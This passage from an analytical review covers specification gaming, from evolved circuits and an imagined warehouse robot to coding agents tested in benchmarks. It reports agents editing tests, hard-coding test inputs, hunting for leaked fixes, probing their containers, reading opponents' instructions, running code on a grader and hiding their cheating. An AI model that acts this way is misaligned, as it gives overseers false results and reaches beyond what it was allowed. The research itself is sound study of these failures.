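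*Back to Basics* (2018), the paper that reported the bug, says the agent scored close to a million points within the episode time limit. Once the platforms start blinking, the agent moves about almost aimlessly and keeps gaining points, so its final score depends mostly on how long the researchers let it play. Lehman and colleagues add that the game's own counter only goes up to 99,999 and rolled over many times. The agent also found a second bug, in which it lured an enemy into jumping off the platform with it, collected points for the kill without losing a life, and repeated this until time ran out.

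It is not even obvious which version of the game should be the standard. The original developers who had never seen the blinking-platform bug had worked on a different version of Q\*bert, which may not contain it. *First return, then explore* (2020) had to make this choice for another Atari game, Montezuma's Revenge. The score in that game rolls over at a million, and the software that runs the game for learning agents treated this as a loss of a million points. The paper reports patching this fault, after which its program beat the human record of 1.2 million. It also reports that a player on its last life could not advance to the next level, which does not happen in the original game. One version of the program avoided this problem by ending each episode at the first death. The paper treated both behaviours as faults to remove, and in the second case it explicitly took the original game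 as the standard. If the Freiburg team had held Q\*bert to the version its developers knew, the million points in Q\*bert might have counted as the product of a simulation error.

The comparisons are more seriously misleading when a strategy exploits a real software vulnerability, as the tic-tac-toe network did when it crashed its opponents by playing an extremely distant move. The opponents ran out of memory in the tournament itself, so the environment comparison shows no problem. If the objective column counts tournament wins, the objective comparison shows none either. A designer would see a failure only if they had thought to include the other students' programs among the things that matter, and in that case they would probably also have limited the size of the board.

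Passing the environment comparison is therefore easy to misread as a good sign. A strategy that passes will do in the target environment whatever it did in training, so if it exploits a vulnerability, it will cause the same damage there.

### What remains of the distinction

Not every behaviour belongs in exactly one category. In a 2002 experiment that Dharna and colleagues retell, Bird and Layzell tried to evolve a physical circuit that would oscillate 25,000 times a second. They left out the capacitors that engineers would normally use to set the frequency. The search instead produced a radio receiver that used tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplified signals from nearby computers.

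The score was flawed because it gave credit for any output, even noise, and measured steadiness over only two milliseconds, or 50 cycles at the intended frequency. The circuit also depended on a real feature of the laboratory that the designers had not considered. Dharna and colleagues classify the case as an exploited environment. A longer sample would have fixed the score and a metal enclosure would have fixed the environment, but either fix alone would have left the other flaw in place.

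The two underlying questions can still be answered once somebody names the target and the objective. A trial can settle whether a strategy works in the target. Whether the outcome serves the objective is harder to establish, because designers leave things out. Neither answer depends on what anyone repairs afterwards, but both can differ between users of the same trained agent. A games company could keep box surfing if players enjoyed it. A team building walking robots would have to change the push rule and train again, and could expect the hiders to stop locking the boxes.

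The distinction between a simulation error and an unmodelled real feature also still holds, and it is more useful for judging danger than the distinction between faulty rewards and faulty environments. Endless running and vanishing ramps both came from gaps in the same environment, and penalties could discourage both. But only the running could work in the real world, because a robot with a board and an open field could run away from its seekers but couldn't push a ramp through a solid wall.

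## What each category predicts when an agent gets new actuators

An owner about to add an actuator wants to predict behaviour that nobody has observed. The warehouse robot has never had a key to the service doors, so its record with the wall, the scanner and the ramp is only indirect evidence of what it will do with one. The strength of that evidence depends partly on how the robot comes to use the key.

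### Fixed policies, retrained policies and planners

Suppose the robot's training has ended. Its policy doesn't include turning a key, so the robot will leave the key alone and keep using the ramp or rescanning its parcel.

Permissions are an exception, because they can change what an old action does. The robot may have been pushing on the locked service doors occasionally, with no effect. Unlocking them adds no action to $A$, but it changes the dynamics $T$, and the next push takes the robot outside. Before the owner grants a permission to a robot with a fixed policy, she should search its logs for failed attempts.

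More often, the owner trains the robot further with the new actuator. How quickly it finds uses for the actuator depends on how much of its earlier learning carries over, and the hide-and-seek experiments give reason not to assume that much will. Baker and colleagues gave their trained agents five new tests and compared their performance with that of agents that started from scratch and agents that had trained only to seek out unfamiliar situations.

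| Test | What the agent had to do | Effect of earlier hide-and-seek training |
|---|---|---|
| Lock and Return | Find and lock a box, then return to the start | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Sequential Lock | Lock four boxes in an order it had to discover | Slightly better than both |
| Construction from Blueprint | Put boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Object Counting | Count boxes that had disappeared behind a wall | Slightly worse than exploration training |
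| Shelter Construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final reward as starting from scratch, but slightly slower |

The last result is the most surprising, since hiders had been building shelters for hundreds of millions of rounds. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents did better where they could reuse general ways of representing the scene, and that their skills were too tied to the original game to transfer. Agents from later stages of hide-and-seek had better memories, but performance on the two construction tasks was unrelated to stage.

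The networks were small (1.6 million parameters) and the tests used the same actions as the game, so the results are only indirect evidence about new actuators. They do show that an agent can become expert at using a tool for one purpose and gain hardly any advantage in using it for another.

A planner, by contrast, has a model of what its actions do, and before acting it searches the model for a sequence that should earn a high reward. If the model covers the key, the planner can use the key on the first day, for a purpose that training never rewarded. Its past behaviour is then a weaker guide to what it will do than its current reward. If the model doesn't cover the key, the planner is in the same position as a fixed policy until it learns what the key does.

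### What a larger set of actions guarantees

For agents that retrain or plan, some consequences of a new actuator follow from simple mathematics. Let $\Pi$ be the set of policies available with the old actuators, and $\Pi'$ the set available once the agent has the new one too. Assume that the old actions keep their effects and that the agent can leave the new actuator unused. Then $\Pi'$ contains every policy in $\Pi$, and

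$$\max_{\pi\in\Pi'} J(\pi;\tilde r,T)\;\ge\;\max_{\pi\in\Pi} J(\pi;\tilde r,T),$$

where $T$ now covers the new actions as well. The best attainable proxy return cannot fall, because the agent could always do what it did before.

The agent may not attain that return. A heavy gripper may slow the robot down, which breaks the first assumption, and a different set of controls can be harder to learn. In hide-and-seek, Baker and colleagues found that giving each agent its own locking mechanism, instead of one for the whole team, could drastically increase how much experience the agents needed.

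The same inequality holds for the true objective, so with the new actuator some policy is always at least as good for the owner as the best old one. But the agent selects for $\tilde r$, not $r^*$. The policy with the highest proxy return in $\Pi'$ may be a new one, and the inequality puts no lower limit on its true return. Skalse and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that optimising a proxy can make the true reward arbitrarily low if the proxy depends on only some of the features that matter. The result holds under certain assumptions, including diminishing returns and rising opportunity costs.

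A new actuator can also make a safe proxy unsafe, because whether two rewards are hackable depends on the set of policies. Adding policies can create a pair of policies that the two rewards rank in opposite orders, but it can't remove an existing pair. In one version of the cleaning-robot example from Skalse and colleagues, the owner values a clean attic at 1, a clean bedroom at 1.5 and a clean kitchen at 2, while the proxy gives one point per room. This proxy is safe for a robot that either cleans a room or leaves it alone, because any two rooms are worth at least 2.5, more than any single room, and all three are worth more than any two.

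If the robot in the example also gets a pressure washer, it can clean a garage that the owner values at 3. The proxy still gives one point per room, so the attic and bedroom together score 2 and the garage scores 1. The owner values the attic and bedroom at 2.5 together, and so prefers the garage. If the robot has time for only one of these options, it will wrongly choose the attic and bedroom, even though the reward hasn't changed.

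The robot with the pressure washer misses an opportunity but does no damage. Also, when policies can vary smoothly, nearly every proxy is hackable even without new actuators, so it is more useful for an owner to ask how much she could lose than whether the proxy is hackable.

### The warehouse robot gets a label printer

The owner of the warehouse robot has by now changed the scanner so that each label counts only once. Some parcels arrive with torn labels, so she fits the robot with a printer to replace them. The totals for an eight-hour shift rest on these assumptions:

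- The printer can produce the label of any order still waiting in the warehouse.
- When the scanner reads a label, the database closes that order. If the label is on the wrong parcel, a customer gets nothing, which the owner counts as −1. A real delivery counts as 1.
- Sticking on a label and scanning it takes eight minutes. A trip down the ramp takes 23 minutes, as before.
- The simulator represents the printer and the scanner correctly, but its thin wall still lets the robot through.

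| Strategy | Reward in the simulator | Reward in the real building | Value to the owner |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary carrying | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Passing through the thin wall | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Rescanning one parcel | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 ramp trips | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 20 ramp trips and 2 false labels | 22 | 22 | 18 |
| 10 ramp trips and 31 false labels | 41 | 41 | −21 |
| One parcel from beside the exit and 59 false labels | 60 | 60 | −58 |

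With the printer, the highest reward the agent can earn in the real building triples from 20 to 60, but the owner's value from the highest-reward strategy falls from 20 to −58.

One robot has learned to go through the wall, another to rescan a parcel and a third to use the ramp. If their policies are fixed, all three ignore the printer and stay in their old rows. If the owner instead trains them thoroughly in the simulator with the printer, all three end up in the bottom row because it has the highest reward, so a robot's earlier trick doesn't help predict where it ends up. The wall robot, which would have been merely useless in the real building, becomes as harmful as the others. A planner whose model includes the printer and the scanner could go straight to the bottom row on its first shift.

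The robots' histories might affect how quickly they get there. The rescanning robot already holds a parcel under the scanner and needs only a fresh label. The ramp robot starts with an honest strategy, but its reward rises with each step away from it. Twenty ramp trips leave 20 minutes to spare, enough for two false labels, and each ramp trip it then gives up makes time for two or three more.

If the owner had left the scanner alone, rescanning would still earn 100 points a shift, and training would not favor false labels, which earn 60. Her repair removed an exploit that wasted the robot's time, and once the robot had a printer, its best remaining strategy was to cheat customers. The repair relied on each label belonging to one parcel, which was true until the robot could print labels. Rescanning had shown the more general problem that the robot was rewarded for scans rather than deliveries.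 An owner who recognized this would have been wary of any actuator that makes scans easier to produce.

### Tricks that only work in a simulator

We can confidently predict that the wall trick will fail in the real building, whatever else the robot can do, because adding a printer doesn't change how solid the walls are.

The search that found the trick might carry over. On this argument, training thorough enough to find a simulator flaw, such as a thin wall, is thorough enough to find a real weakness once the robot has an actuator that can reach it.

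One objection to this argument is that the thoroughness belongs to the training process, so a fixed policy doesn't have it. Some bugs are also very easy to find. Robert Feldt's algorithm for stopping aircraft found the overflow almost at once, which is little evidence of how it would do with a well-hidden fault. Finally, a hide-and-seek agent could play hundreds of millions of rounds in a simulator, but no owner would let a real robot try hundreds of millions of ways of using a printer. The argument is therefore strongest when the owner plans to continue training by the same method, in a simulator accurate enough to contain the real weakness.

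A new actuator can also bring new simulation errors, and a single one can spoil an otherwise good model. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives an exact limit on how far ahead an agent can safely plan in a faulty model. As in the paper's rougher bound, rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step and $\delta$ is the largest share of probability that the model misplaces. If $\varepsilon$ is the largest reversal the designer will tolerate, the agent is safe up to an effective horizon of

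$$H(\varepsilon,\delta)=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

If the designer tolerates a reversal worth one step of reward ($\varepsilon = 1$), the formula simplifies to $1 + 1/\sqrt{\delta}$. For a simulator that misplaces at most 0.1 per cent of the probability, the limit is about 33 steps. If the agent then gets a printer, and the simulator misplaces up to 10 per cent of the probability for the printer's effects, the limit drops to about four steps. Because $\delta$ is a maximum over all actions, this happens however well the simulator represents driving and lifting. Beyond four steps, a large reversal is possible but not certain.

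### Physical effects nobody had listed

An exploit of a real feature doesn't require a simulator. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) evolved his frequency detector over 5,000 generations by configuring a real chip for each candidate and measuring what it did. The circuit had to tell a wave of 1,000 cycles a second from one of 10,000, without the clock or timing components that an engineer would have used.

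According to Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, the timing of Thompson's circuit relied on an electrical property of the chip, possibly stray capacitance, that changed the delays in its internal signals according to the input frequency. Lehman and colleagues add that the circuit worked less well when Thompson disabled parts with no connection to it, because those parts had been influencing it through some electromagnetic coupling. His search could therefore use physical effects in the chip as well as the switches he had given it.

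Bird and Layzell had similar experiences in their oscillator experiments, which also produced the accidental radio. They ran the search 20 times with ten transistors, and half of the runs produced an oscillator within 1 per cent of the target frequency. Swapping the transistors for supposedly identical ones could change the frequency by 30 per cent. A simulation that included all the stray capacitance the researchers expected did not oscillate at all.

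Even the laboratory equipment became part of some circuits. Layzell had earlier evolved circuits that worked only while he was measuring them, because they used his oscilloscope as a path to earth. Some of the later oscillators stopped when a soldering iron on a nearby bench was disconnected from the mains. Reloading them made them work again, whether or not the iron was on, but only if the switches were set in the original order.

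Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could hardly have produced the radio, because the experimenter has to specify every way the surroundings can affect a simulated circuit, and the search can use only those. A search on physical hardware can also use effects that nobody specified. The same reasoning applies to actuators. A label printer bolted onto a real robot also gives it a source of heat, a kilogram of extra weight and a supply of sticky paper, all of which the robot could use even if its owner doesn't think of them as actuators.

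Exploits of real features don't always carry over, however. The radio needed nearby computers, and Thompson's circuit needed one particular chip at the laboratory's temperature. An exploit of shared software is more worrying than an exploit of a physical quirk that may exist in only one room, because the same vulnerability exists on every machine that runs the program, and the agent could use it on any of them it can reach.

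The tic-tac-toe network that crashed its opponents shows how a new actuator can make such a vulnerability exploitable. According to Lehman and colleagues, the network's designer had encoded moves in an unusual way that let the network select squares extremely far away. The opponents' programs already had the memory problem, but a network that could select only nearby squares could not have exploited it this way, however long it trained.

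### Flawed rewards and more capable agents

A reward exploit gives the most direct reason to expect trouble from a new actuator. The argument has four premises:

1. The agent, or its further training, favours whatever earns more proxy reward.
2. The owner keeps the same proxy reward when she adds the actuator.
3. That reward pays for something she doesn't want.
4. The old exploit still works, or the actuator makes a better-paid one possible.

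If all four premises hold, the exploitation will continue unless the intended behaviour now earns more reward. A fixed policy doesn't satisfy the first premise. The owner can make the second false by repairing the reward, although, as in the printer example, a repair can stop one exploit without removing its cause.

A new actuator can also make the intended behaviour earn more reward than the exploit. With the original scanner, rescanning earned 100 points and ordinary carrying 10. If the robot gets a trolley that holds 12 parcels and takes no longer per trip, ordinary carrying earns 120. Training would then favour carrying, even though the reward is as flawed as before. A reward exploit is therefore a reason to check whether a new actuator helps the exploit or the intended behaviour more.

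Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested how the effects of flawed rewards change as agents become more capable. They wrote nine deliberately imperfect proxies for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They then trained networks of different sizes, the largest with 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. Five of the proxies led to a fall in true reward.

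| Flaw in the proxy | Example | Proxies that led to a fall in true reward |
|---|---|---:|
| Wrong weights | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | 1 of 4 |
| Substitute measure | Average speed in place of commuting time | 3 of 4 |
| Too narrow a scope | Speed measured only near a junction | 1 of 1 |

Nine hand-picked proxies are too few to establish rates, but the warehouse reward, which counts scans instead of deliveries, has the same kind of flaw as three of the five proxies that failed.

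In four of the five cases, the fall was sudden. In one traffic task, cars joined a motorway from a slip road, and the reward used average speed as a proxy for commuting time. Smaller networks learned to merge while slowing the other traffic slightly, but larger ones learned to stop on the slip road and never merge. In a hypothetical example, if one car merges and all 20 cars then travel at 25 metres per second, the average is 25. If that car stops on the slip road and the other 19 drive at 30, the average rises to 28.5, so the proxy reward is higher even though the stopped car never finishes its journey.

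In the insulin task the change was gradual. The true objective was to keep costs low for a patient who couldn't afford the safest treatment. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so preventing one visit saves money only if it takes fewer than about 4,200 extra units. A richer patient might still prefer the larger network for its lower risk.

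In the experiment that came closest to adding an actuator, Pan and colleagues varied how precisely a traffic agent could set acceleration. They rounded its choice to the nearest multiple of a fixed amount, then made that amount smaller while keeping the network the same size. The proxy reward stayed roughly constant and the true reward fell. The inequality for larger action sets allows this, since halving the amount keeps all the old actions and adds new ones in between. The result is weaker evidence about printers and keys, because finer control of an accelerator doesn't give a car any new kind of effect on the world.

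More capable agents can also do better under a flawed reward, as with the trolley. In one version of Riverraid, the proxy rewarded a plane for staying alive and shooting little, while the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew more skilfully and passed more checkpoints, which earn points, so both rewards rose. But some agents found a bug that holds the plane still at the start of the level while the game continues, which let them stay alive without shooting.

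The sudden falls limit what an owner can learn from a cautious trial. Even if a small network prints only honest labels, a larger one may behave differently. Pan and colleagues tested whether detectors could catch such changes by comparing how a new policy and a trusted one choose actions in the same situations. One detector rated a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one 88.9 per cent of the time in a traffic task, but only 45.2 per cent of the time in the pandemic task, where guessing would give 50. A new actuator makes this comparison harder to interpret because the trusted policy never prints anything, so replacing a torn label would look as unusual as printing a false one.

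### Good strategies and clean records

Finding the ramp suggests that the robot, or its training, is good at making use of its surroundings. Whether this should reassure the owner depends on the objective that skill will serve next. Lehman and colleagues describe experiments, led by Sara Mitri, in which small wheeled robots evolved to find food and avoid poison. The robots could signal to each other only with a blue light, and they used it differently depending on what they gained from it. In conditions meant to favour altruism, they evolved to light up at the food. In some other cases, once robots had learned to treat blue as a sign of food, their competitors evolved to light up at the poison instead. Some competing robots still lit up at the food but drove behind it, where the others could not see them.

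A record without exploits also gives only limited reassurance about new actuators. Suppose the owner has repaired both the simulated wall and the scanner. In every row of the warehouse table without false labels, the proxy reward now equals the value to her. A ramp robot without a printer could work under this reward for years without a fault, and its record would be accurate. That record would be good evidence against flaws that the robot's existing actuators could have exposed and that its training had time to find, but it would be no evidence about a flaw that takes a printer to expose.

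She might therefore test the robot with the printer in a mock warehouse first, which is sensible if the robot behaves there as it would in the real one. Lehman and colleagues describe how Charles Ofria tried to stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. His system tested each new mutant in a separate environment and removed any that copied itself faster than its parent.

Speeds held steady for a while and then rose again. The test always used the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. After Ofria varied the inputs, organisms evolved that used their speed-boosting abilities only some of the time, so some passed the test by luck. They didn't need to understand the test, because it removed the organisms that showed their speed. Ofria solved the problem by tracking speeds along each line of descent and removing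 any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

### Withholding an actuator

The owner could also decide not to fit the printer. That would prevent false labels, but it is hard to be sure what a robot can do with the actuators it still has. One robot arm, for example, forced open its disabled gripper. The researchers were using the algorithm behind the elbow-walking gait to collect ways of moving a small box to as many places as possible. With a working gripper, the arm could grasp the box and even throw it into a basket.

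Lehman and colleagues report that, with the gripper disabled, the arm first pushed the box towards its own base, then swept across the table fast enough to jam the box between its fingers, and could carry it to a wide range of positions. The researchers had removed the command to open the fingers, but the arm still had the fingers and was strong enough to ram them against an object.

In a 1996 experiment, also in that collection, Moriarty and Miikkulainen were evolving networks to steer a simulated robot arm to points in mid-air, and a change to the simulator accidentally disabled the motor that turned the whole robot. The arm still reached its targets by repeatedly moving its elbow slowly away from the target and then whipping it back, so that inertia turned the entire robot a little each time. Evolution took five times as long as before, which led the researchers to watch the arm and discover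 that the motor was disabled.

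## The three categories in language models that use tools

A language model with a command line has many more ways to act than a robot arm with a disabled gripper. *Coding or Cheating?* describes a coding agent as a language model, which only reads and writes text, and an ordinary program that runs the commands the model writes and returns the results. This repeats until the model replies without a command. The agent's actuators are whatever those commands can reach, usually some files and the software on the machine, and sometimes the internet.

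### The sandbox is a real computer

Karl Sims's swimmers moved through an approximate simulation of water, but a coding agent usually trains in a container, a sealed-off part of a real computer with the same kind of operating system, programming languages and version-control software as a developer's laptop. Deleting a file in the container works just as it does on the laptop. The training dynamics $\tilde T$ and the real dynamics $T^*$ are therefore almost the same for most of what the agent can do, so the reality gap that makes many simulator exploits useless on a real machine is small. A software vulnerability that an agent learns to use in training is probably an unmodelled real feature, and other computers may well share it.

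Some simulation errors remain. For example, careless builders of coding exercises leave the finished fix in a project's version history. A model can pass the exercise by copying that fix, but this fails on new bugs because nobody has fixed them yet. Similarly, the robot can get through the warehouse's thin wall only in the simulator.

However, the wall robot only bumps into a wall in the real building, while an agent searching for an answer that isn't there can read a lot along the way. *Coding or Cheating?* points out that searches which found nothing in its sealed container would, on a developer's workstation, reach the home directory, other projects and login credentials. An exploit that depends on a simulation error can therefore fail in the target environment and still do harm there if the attempt uses real actuators.

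### Gaming a reward and gaming a task

The warehouse robot's reward both shaped the robot's behaviour in training and measured how well a shift had gone. For a finished language model, these two functions are separate. A user describes a task, the model works on it, and the tests at the end usually don't change the model. The essay *Confusion around the term reward hacking* therefore distinguishes two things that people call reward hacking. In "misspecified-reward exploitation", training reinforces a strategy that the developers would have preferred not to reward, as in the boat race. In "task gaming", a model cheats on a task set in the prompt, whether or not training ever rewarded cheating.

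A model may exploit its training reward without gaming any particular task, for example by learning to flatter people because its training rewarded answers they liked. Models can also learn to game tasks without exploiting a reward in training. The essay cites experiments in which this happened even though every training reward was correct, or after training on documents about reward hacking. It also mentions speculation that training with sound rewards can teach persistence, which turns into cheating when the model can't make progress honestly.

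*Coding or Cheating?* argues for a more direct cause: some training environments leaked answers, and models learned to look for them. This is plausible because different models use similar sequences of commands. But the paper studied finished models, not their training, so it cannot rule out the other explanations.

The cause matters for predicting the effect of giving a model a new actuator. The previous section's argument about flawed rewards applies only if the agent, or its further training, favours whatever earns more proxy reward. A finished model that receives no reward meets this condition only if it tends to pursue the visible score of whatever task it is given. If it does, repairing one task's scoring won't stop it from pursuing the score on the next. The essay calls task gaming "more of a nuisance than an immediate threat", and its main concern is that models which cheat subtly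 will do poor safety research. "Nuisance" is a fair description of a model that fakes a test result in a container, but it may not be for one with access to other people's computers.

### Tests that no honest program can pass

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured task gaming by setting coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while one test passes only if the function rejects 7. A correct program fails that test, so any program that passes has departed from the instructions. They altered tests in two existing task collections: LiveCodeBench, which has short self-contained problems, and SWE-bench, which has bugs from real software projects. They told agents to put the instructions first, to leave the tests alone and to stop and explain if a test was wrong.

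GPT-5 nevertheless passed 76 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks in which one expected value was wrong, and 54 per cent of those in which two tests contradicted each other. On the short problems with one wrong value, it passed only 2.9 per cent. Zhong and colleagues found four methods:

- editing the tests;
- writing special cases for the exact inputs that the tests use;
- keeping a count of calls, so that the same input can give different answers;
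- redefining comparison, so that an object counts as equal to whatever a test expects.

Editing the tests is reward tampering, if "reward" includes the score on a task given in a prompt. Writing special cases for the tests and counting calls are ordinary reward exploits, because the tests still work as written. Redefining comparison is a borderline case, like the claw that hovered in front of the camera. The agent changes only its own program, but the tests use that program to check whether two things are equal.

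The researchers then restricted access to the tests, which comes close to a direct experiment on actuators. When agents could read the tests but not change them, and the scoring undid any edits, tampering stopped working but the other methods still worked. The restriction was particularly effective for Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated mainly by editing tests. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder used test editing in more than 79 per cent of their successful cheats on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, while GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four methods in more than 14 per cent of theirs. Predicting the effect of removing an actuator therefore required knowing which method an agent used, as well as whether it cheated.

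Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero. Most of the remaining passes seemed to come from programs written broadly enough to handle unexpected tests. But hiding the tests also made agents worse at the original, solvable tasks, because they could no longer use the tests to find mistakes in their code. Letting agents read the tests but not edit them restored performance on those tasks.

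Cheating fell when the researchers let agents end a task by reporting that it needed a person's attention. On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12, but Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Like the warehouse robot's trolley, this option made the behaviour the owner wanted easier. By contrast, a fuller set of tools raised both honest performance and cheating on SWE-bench. Zhong and colleagues suspect that companies train models mostly with such tools, so the increase may reflect familiarity with the tools as well as new opportunities.

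### Looking for the answer elsewhere

*Coding or Cheating?* measured attempts to find an answer separately from success, because there was no answer to find. It tested eight models on 20 hard tasks from three large open-source projects, with three runs per task. The models worked in a container with no network connection and with every later version removed from the project history. They could read files but not change them.

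Nearly every model still looked for the finished fix at some point, typically after an honest attempt had stalled. The mildest searches used ordinary version-control commands to look for later versions. In more serious cases, models searched the version-control software's internal storage for discarded material, and in the most serious, they went outside the project to search the disk or probe the container's boundaries. On two tasks, none of the eight models looked for the fix. Claude Opus 4.8, a separate baseline, did only one thing on the paper's list, inspecting installed software in a task about a build failure, which the paper classes as normal engineering. The paper reports no overall rate.

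Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) do give rates in *Shortcutting the Fix*, and also tested what happens without a network. They ran three models three times on each of 300 tasks from a multilingual version of SWE-bench, after removing later versions from the local history. The same three models then read every transcript and voted on whether the agent had tried to obtain an existing solution and whether it had succeeded.

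| Model | Attempts, with network | Attempts, without | Successes, with network | Successes, without |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.7% | 58.7% | 43.8% | 25.2% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 84.7% | 83.3% | 71.2% | 23.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 90.1% | 91.0% | 79.2% | 34.0% |

Removing the network connection hardly changed how often the agents tried, but it cut their successes by between two fifths and two thirds. Many of the remaining successes presumably came from memory, since a model may have seen the project's later code in training, and no container can block that. An owner who looked only at successes would conclude that the agents without a network were much better behaved.

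An instruction had a larger effect. When Ludwig and colleagues told agents to write their own solution and listed the sources they must not use, attempts fell to between 9.4 and 14.2 per cent. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, gave agents a vaguer warning not to rely on strategies that would limit how well their results generalised. This reduced cheating by only about 6 percentage points, from a base above 50 per cent. The tasks differ too much to attribute the whole difference to the wording, but naming the forbidden sources plausibly helped.

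### When looking up the answer is good engineering

The original instructions in Ludwig and colleagues' experiment neither allowed nor prohibited looking up a solution. A programmer who is repairing a bug at work and finds that the project's developers have already published a fix should normally use it, because writing a new one would waste time and might introduce new mistakes. Downloading the fix is a valid strategy, perhaps an unforeseen one, if the owner wants working software, since it works in the target environment and serves the objective, but it is a reward exploit if the owner wants to measure how well a model can program.

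Researchers disagree about whether writing code from a remembered solution is ordinary skill or an exploit. Ludwig and colleagues count it as an exploit. *Coding or Cheating?* counts it as honest work, because the model already has the knowledge when the task begins. Either position can be reasonable, depending on the purpose. Benchmark designers who want to predict performance on new bugs have reason to exclude remembered solutions, but a company repairing an old bug does not.

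Transcripts can also make an honest mistake look like cheating. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which agents repair faults in running business applications. In one variant, a hidden process restored the fault about once a second. The agent falsely reported that it had solved the problem in 11 of 17 runs, but each time it had first tested its repair and seen the test succeed before the fault returned. Fu and colleagues therefore describe the reports as overconfident. Nothing suggests that those agents had noticed the fault persisting and concealed it.

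### Loopholes planted on purpose

Researchers can avoid some arguments about transcripts by planting a loophole and automatically recording whether an agent uses it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) does this in 21 text games, including Wordle, Sudoku and Battleship. Each agent could use a small file system alongside the game. In single-player games, the file system held a solution file or a faulty version of the game's code. In two-player games, it held the opponent's private instructions and a file that let the agent add text to what its opponent would see. Twelve models played five runs of each game setting, with three games per run, and a run counted if the agent used a loophole at least once.

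| Planted loophole | Average rate | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Solution file | 12.7% | 0% (three models) | 56.3% (Grok 4.1 Fast) |
| Bug in the game's rules | 34.8% | 8% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 50% (Qwen3.6 Plus) |
| Reading the opponent's instructions | 17.5% | 0% (five models) | 60% (GLM-5.1) |
| Adding to the opponent's input | 3.8% | 0% (seven models) | 31.4% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

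The bug in the rules is the clearest dynamics exploit. In the Tower of Hanoi, the faulty code let an agent put a larger disk on a smaller one. Reading the solution file is closer to a reward exploit, because it leaves the game's rules intact but fails the objective of working the answer out. Across the twelve models, the correlation between the rates of these two exploits is about 0.01, calculated from the published rates. It should be clearly positive if agents had a general tendency to exploit whatever they found. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the bugs least and tampered with its opponent's input most. Roth and colleagues conclude that a model's behaviour in one setting does not predict its behaviour in another.

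This is evidence against predicting the effects of a new actuator from a single type of exploit, but the evidence is limited. Each model had at most 25 runs for the bugs, and some bugs were much easier to find than others. A weak player might also put a large disk on a small one by accident. Better measurements might show a relationship that these rates are too noisy to show.

It is much easier to predict whether an agent will repeat an exploit it has already used. In a separate test, agents played ten games of Wordle in a row with memory of the earlier games. Once an agent had read the hidden answer, it nearly always did so again, no doubt partly because it then knew where to look. Explicitly forbidding hacks reduced them but did not eliminate them. Threatening to replace the model if it lost had little effect, though Claude and Gemini cheated less under this threat.

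Roth and colleagues also found more cheating in harder games, which agrees with *Coding or Cheating?*. Zhong and colleagues found the opposite in *ImpossibleBench*, with more cheating on tasks whose original versions were easy. The results may be compatible. No task in *ImpossibleBench* had an honest solution, so an easy original didn't make the task easier to solve honestly. It probably made the code easier to understand, though, and an agent has to understand the code to some extent to cheat.

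### A chessboard and a grader

*Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models asked to win at chess sometimes altered the stored state of the game. The designers of a chess match assume that pieces move only by legal moves, but on a computer the position is stored as data, which an agent with suitable access can change. This is a dynamics exploit that relies on an unmodelled real feature, because stored data can be altered on other computers too. It also fails the objective, unless the user only wanted the program to register a win by any means. AlphaGo's Move 37 also surprised its audience, but AlphaGo could change the board only by playing legal moves.

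*Confusion around the term reward hacking* notes that the chess paper introduces its subject with examples of flawed training rewards but tests only finished models. The study therefore shows task gaming but not where the models learned it. The review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the study's construct validity as reasonable, meaning that it measures roughly what it claims to. The review is more cautious about how fully the study covers specification gaming and how far the result extends to other settings.

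*Incident-Arena* describes a case with more serious implications. In an early version of one task, Fu and colleagues forgot to include the required submission criteria. Claude Opus 5 found a weakness in the environment and ran its own code on the separate machine that did the grading. They describe this as an attack on the grader instead of the task. The weakness was in real software, so the environment comparison from the warehouse example would not have detected it. They report it as an incident from development and do not say how often it happened.

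The chess program and the grader were both part of the test, so the damage stayed inside it. But the agent was not supposed to be able to reach the grader, and it did so through a connection that the builders had provided for other purposes. An owner who read the list of tools in the agent's instructions would not have learned that this was possible.

### Counting the runs that cheated

Evaluators have to decide how to score a run in which a model cheated. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, faced this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release. It reported detecting more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to hide what it had done.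 OpenAI provided access for the evaluation, and its communications and legal team had to approve METR's post.

METR was trying to estimate the model's 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, at which the model succeeds half the time. As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains, METR normally counts runs that break the rules as failures. R&D World gives the results of all three ways of scoring them:

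| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---:|
| Count as failures | about 11.3 hours |
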